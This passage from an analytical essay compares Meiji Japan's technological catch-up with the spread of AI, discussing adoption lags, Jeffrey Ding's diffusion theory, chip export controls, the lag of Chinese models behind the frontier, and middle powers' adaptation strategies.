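Catching up also took a great deal of investment. Between 1891 and 1920, output per worker grew about 2.0 percentage points a year faster in Japan than in Britain. Broadberry and colleagues attribute 1.3 points of that gap to faster growth in capital per worker and only 0.7 to greater efficiency. This split probably understates the contribution of foreign technology, since much of it was built into new machines, which Japan still had to buy.

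### How rare success was

The broadest evidence that technology spreads slowly comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption lags, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the adoption date from how the technology's use grew over time. The lag averaged 45 years but varied widely, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

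Railways are an example of such a lag. Britain opened its first public steam railway in 1825, and Japan opened its first line 47 years later, in 1872. Japan was about average by that measure, but for most of those years it was closed to nearly all foreign trade. Comin and Hobijn found that its growth from the late nineteenth century onward coincided with a narrowing gap in the range of technologies it used. The lag also doesn't measure how quickly a country puts a technology to wide use once it has arrived, and Tang found some sign that Japan did this quickly.

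China faced the same foreign threat as Japan and started with a larger economy and an experienced bureaucracy. Haym and Motin attribute China's failure to the two countries' earlier positions in the world. China had dominated its region for centuries, so its officials had good reason to trust the old methods and a stake in keeping them. Japan had long been secondary to China, and its leaders accepted sooner that they needed to change. Haym and Motin argue that reform succeeds only when both the top leadership and the officials who carry it out believe in it. They compare China to General Motors and Ford, which took many years to adapt to Japanese production methods after decades of dominance.

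The theory is plausible but hard to test on the two cases that prompted it. Tax figures collected by Juhász and colleagues also suggest a rival explanation, that the Chinese government could not have afforded Japan's programme even if it had wanted one. If Haym and Motin are right, Japan caught up quickly partly because of a history of weakness, which no government can adopt as a policy.

In the 1920s and 1930s a group of Ethiopian reformers, whom historians call the Japanizers, took the Meiji government as their model. Emperor Haile Selassie's constitution of 1931 drew heavily on the Japanese one of 1889, and his foreign minister visited Japan the same year. Italy invaded in 1935 and took the capital in 1936, before Ethiopia had time to show whether the Meiji programme would work there. Japan's reformers had 26 years between the Restoration and their first major foreign war, which Japan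 started.

These cases matter because people study Japan precisely because it succeeded. Suppose that twenty latecomers adopt the same policy and each has a 5 percent chance of catching up quickly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If 20 states tried the same policy and only one caught up, a historian who studied only that state would find a determined government and a sensible programme, and might conclude that the policy works. One success proves that a fast catch-up is possible, but it gives little idea of the odds for an average latecomer.

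Estimating those odds requires a list of every state that made a serious attempt, which is difficult to draw up fairly because historians tend to judge how determined a government was by whether it succeeded. If only a handful of countries seriously tried in the nineteenth century, Japan's success is more encouraging than the example of twenty suggests. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore also industrialised quickly after the Second World War, so Japan is no longer the only non-Western success. But they did so about a century after Japan opened to trade, and most other poor countries of the time did not keep up with them.

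## Which parts of the precedent carry over to AI

Few writers on AI seem to have used Meiji Japan as an example, and then only briefly. In *Is it time for an AI restoration?*, Francis (2023) told African readers to pay attention to Japan because it went from feudal to modern in 30 years, which he called the quickest leapfrog in human history. That is far too generous if judged by national income, since the average income in Japan in 1909 was still only about a third of Britain's.

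On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed whether a society can refuse a powerful technology, as Japan's rulers did until the American warships arrived. He concluded that military and economic competition eventually forces countries to adopt what their rivals have. This helps explain why Japan tried to catch up, but China faced similar pressure and did not succeed. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect latecomers in AI to catch up fast.

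Meiji Japan's experience is a closer guide to using AI made elsewhere and adapting it across firms and public services than to building frontier models. Japan bought British battleships long before it could build their equal, and in 1910 its cotton mills matched Lancashire's at running spinning machines but not at designing them. Modern methods took about a century to reach most Japanese workers.

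### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the fullest argument that adaptation matters most. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many sectors can use and improve. Ding argues that the country that leads an industrial revolution is the one that spreads these technologies most widely through its own economy, not, as is commonly thought, the one that dominates the fastest-growing new industry. He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that having the most brilliant Silicon Valley matters less than having good channels between it and places like Iowa City.

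One of Ding's examples, from the ECIPE podcast interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, is chemistry before the First World War. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, and Americans went there for their doctorates. But American colleges such as MIT turned chemical processes into a general discipline, chemical engineering, which industries from petroleum to food preservation could use. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, which Germany never did. Ding thinks the main reason was a large supply of competent engineers, rather than a few brilliant ones.

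On this account, diffusion is slow because each sector has to reorganise its work. American factories first used electric motors to drive whole groups of machines. Electricity changed production much more once each machine had its own motor and owners rearranged their buildings to suit. Electric power took about four decades to raise productivity across the economy. Ding dates the present era of AI from 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and expects no huge effect on any country's productivity before 2030. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI. By his count, 159 American universities meet a low quality bar for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China.

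Ding's chapter on Japan covers the 1980s and 1990s, not the Meiji era. In those decades Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. The Meiji record still illustrates his distinction, since a few spinning towns transformed Japan's exports decades before most Japanese workers became much more productive. But Ding compares countries already near the frontier and asks which will pull ahead, so his theory does not predict how quickly a country far behind can catch up.

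In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly welcome Ding's emphasis on diffusion but doubt that governments can do much with it. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that few politicians plan decades ahead. He also finds the book "devoid of politics" because it mostly leaves out who loses when a technology spreads. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to say beforehand which kinds of school and training work, instead of inferring it from where a technology spread.

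Ding replied that researchers can spot general-purpose technologies fairly early, for instance by counting the fields whose patents use a technology's vocabulary. He conceded that he had not specified what good training institutions look like. Their form has changed, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but they still serve to broaden engineering knowledge. This offers little guidance to a government that wants to copy a policy. The theory is still testable because Ding published his university counts before the outcome is known, and it would be weakened if China spread AI faster.

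David Kang objected in the same roundtable that Japan never had much chance of overtaking the United States, because it had about a third of the population. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match its total output with a quarter of its income per head. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He also put Japan's population at about half of America's, which is more accurate, and noted that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 percent. Ding's measure is better for judging whether a country has caught up in technology, though Kang's is reasonable for military power.

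Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. Ding's reply left the question open. It may be the biggest uncertainty in applying his theory, because an AI system that can do engineering work would let a country import some of the skills it would otherwise have to teach.

### Written knowledge and practical skill

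The Meiji state paid for translations because there was so little technical writing in Japanese. In AI that barrier has almost gone. Researchers post their papers online, and machine translation puts them into most major languages in seconds. Anyone may also download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so latecomers can get a working system as well as descriptions of one. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

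This makes AI far easier to start using than cotton machinery was in 1870, but it helps every latecomer at once, so a country gains no lead over its neighbours from papers they can all read. Any edge Japan gained from technical books came partly because most other languages outside Europe still had so few.

An open-weight model does not come with full instructions for making another. AI companies keep much of what they know about training to themselves, whereas Britain published its patents. Some of it is also tacit, such as how to recognise early that a training run is going wrong. Japan's cotton industry had the same problem with tacit knowledge, as Kanegafuchi found when it took over mills with nearly the same machines as its own.

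Adopting AI also takes practical skill. Ding told ECIPE that a business where one employee plays with a chatbot has not really adopted AI, and that some Chinese hospitals' announcements about using the Chinese model DeepSeek were publicity stunts.

Meiji Japan hired foreign instructors to pass on tacit knowledge, and software may be part of the modern equivalent. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with Reed (2026) that much of the talent at the leading AI companies already consists of coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs. A latecomer that can rent these agents gets some of the skill it lacks without waiting for its schools to produce it. But the supplier can withdraw the agents, while the engineers trained at the Imperial College of Engineering stayed in Japan after their teachers went home.

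### Access to machines and chips

Britain lifted its restrictions on textile machinery exports in 1843, 24 years before Japan's first spinning mill opened. By the 1880s the British manufacturer Platt Brothers was adapting its machines for use in Osaka. Japan's difficulties were paying for the machines and learning to run them.

The United States, by contrast, restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could get round these controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for the advanced chips they use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). An equivalent British rule would have stopped Japanese spinners from renting time in a mill in Bombay.

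America's allies face a milder version of the problem. Leicht told Reed that a group of countries building its own frontier model would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, more than are currently for sale. He doubts that the United States would keep exporting them to a project it could not control. Forethought, a research organisation, also thinks access to frontier models is under threat, and wants the allies to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

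Ding thinks American policymakers worry too much about innovations leaking to China, but Wei and Solingen's criticism of his theory is strong on this point. They argue that it concentrates on domestic institutions and may undervalue the international setting, including when a leading power will let its technology spread. Meiji Japan industrialised at a time when the leading power readily sold its technology.

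### How far behind Chinese models are

Chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from staying fairly close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

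Some later results suggested a smaller gap. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills and found two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Front-end coding is a narrow skill that covers the parts of a website or program that users see. CAISI made a preliminary comparison of Kimi K3 with American models, but it estimated the model's hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

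The most recent estimate, from late November 2026, is less favourable to China. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, also described as a record low.

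These figures do not form a trend, since 6 percent could not be a record low in June if the same measure had already stood at 2.7 percent in April. Percentages also depend heavily on how hard the test is. Two models that answer nearly every question correctly will score similarly, even if one is much better at harder work. A lag in months avoids that problem and is easier to compare with the Meiji record.

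### A frontier that moves every few months

An eight-month lag would hardly have mattered in the nineteenth century. Japan's first mills were based on British technology that was often decades old. American GDP per head took about 35 years to double in the Meiji period, so a country eight months behind on the same path would have been little more than 1 percent poorer.

AI is improving much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a country's best model stays eight months behind, the frontier model's time horizon is longer by a factor of

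2^(8 / 3.6) ≈ 4.7.

The same formula gives the cost of other lags.

| Months behind the frontier | Frontier time horizon as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 14 | 14.8 |

If the frontier model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, a model eight months behind can do tasks that take about 5.2 hours. If the lag stays the same for a year, both time horizons grow tenfold, to about 240 and 52 hours. The follower has improved but is still eight months behind, much as Meiji Japan grew richer while falling further behind the United States.

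To close an eight-month lag in two years, the follower would have to make 32 months of frontier progress in 24 months, improving a third faster than the leader for the whole period.

The factor of 4.7 is only a rough guide. It combines the lag on CAISI's tests with the growth rate on METR's, so it holds only if Chinese models are equally far behind on both. If time horizons took twice as long to double, the factor would be about 2.2. A model that can do tasks five times as long also isn't necessarily five times as valuable to an economy.

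Leicht gave Reed reasons why a lead of a few months might matter little and why it might matter a lot. If an American company discovers a better material a few months before a European company does, but both need 24 months to manufacture a product, the lead may be worth little. If AI also speeds up manufacturing, the leader could patent discoveries first and start each round of improvement earlier, so its advantage would compound.

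The cost of reaching the frontier is also rising. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion. For Gerschenkron's latecomers, by contrast, waiting meant there was more technology to borrow. Building models slightly behind the frontier may still be much cheaper. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach that uses less computing power, perhaps with some loss of performance.

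### Who can put AI to use

For most countries, the more immediate problem is absorptive capacity, the ability to adopt and use technology developed elsewhere. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reported in *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025) that two in three people use AI in some rich economies, compared with about 5 percent in many poor ones.

A gap in AI use could close quickly. If the share of users in a poor country doubled every year, it would go from 5 percent to two-thirds in less than four years. Adaptation is likely to take longer. Ding told ECIPE about a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology was reaching leading firms in different countries sooner than it used to, but that the gap between those firms and the rest of the economy had widened within each country. Meiji Japan had a similar split.

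The Great Divergence is historians' term for the income gap that opened, largely in the nineteenth century, between the industrialising West and most of the world. UNDP warns that AI could cause another, after decades in which many poorer countries had been catching up. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers raised a similar possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), from the standpoint of a country that expects to be ahead.

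Both warnings compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, and Japan is the best-known exception to that pattern. But Japan did not come close to British income per head until 1970, and catching up that slowly would be little comfort to a government that hopes to avoid falling behind in the next ten years. UNDP's usage figures show how unequally countries use AI now, but a single comparison cannot show that the gap is widening.

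### The case for competing in adaptation

In *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers were never going to win the race to build the best AI models, and should compete instead to adapt imported ones to their economies and governments. By middle powers they mean countries that have capable institutions and industries but cannot develop frontier AI. They expect the adaptation to take a generation.

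The proposal has much in common with what Japan did, since it relies on borrowed technology and on a working state and economy to absorb it, which many of the poorest countries lack. It is also consistent with Ding's view that a country can gain from a general-purpose technology without having invented it. But Leicht and Ball acknowledge that the plan depends on contracts and other arrangements to guarantee access to foreign models. They also want middle powers to find ways to support their citizens if AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, and from middle powers to the countries that build the models.

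Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually limit a country's choices in defence, industry and politics, even if it remains formally independent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests that countries specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI powers, pool efforts with others, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

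Leicht told Reed that middle powers can fully protect themselves from losing access only by building their own frontier model, which he thinks they probably won't do. He would prefer them to make themselves hard to replace in the American supply chain by controlling things AI companies need, such as specialised manufacturing. He thinks Japan, South Korea and several European countries are well placed to do this. Meiji Japan had no comparable hold over Britain, but it hardly needed one as long as British firms wanted to sell it machines.
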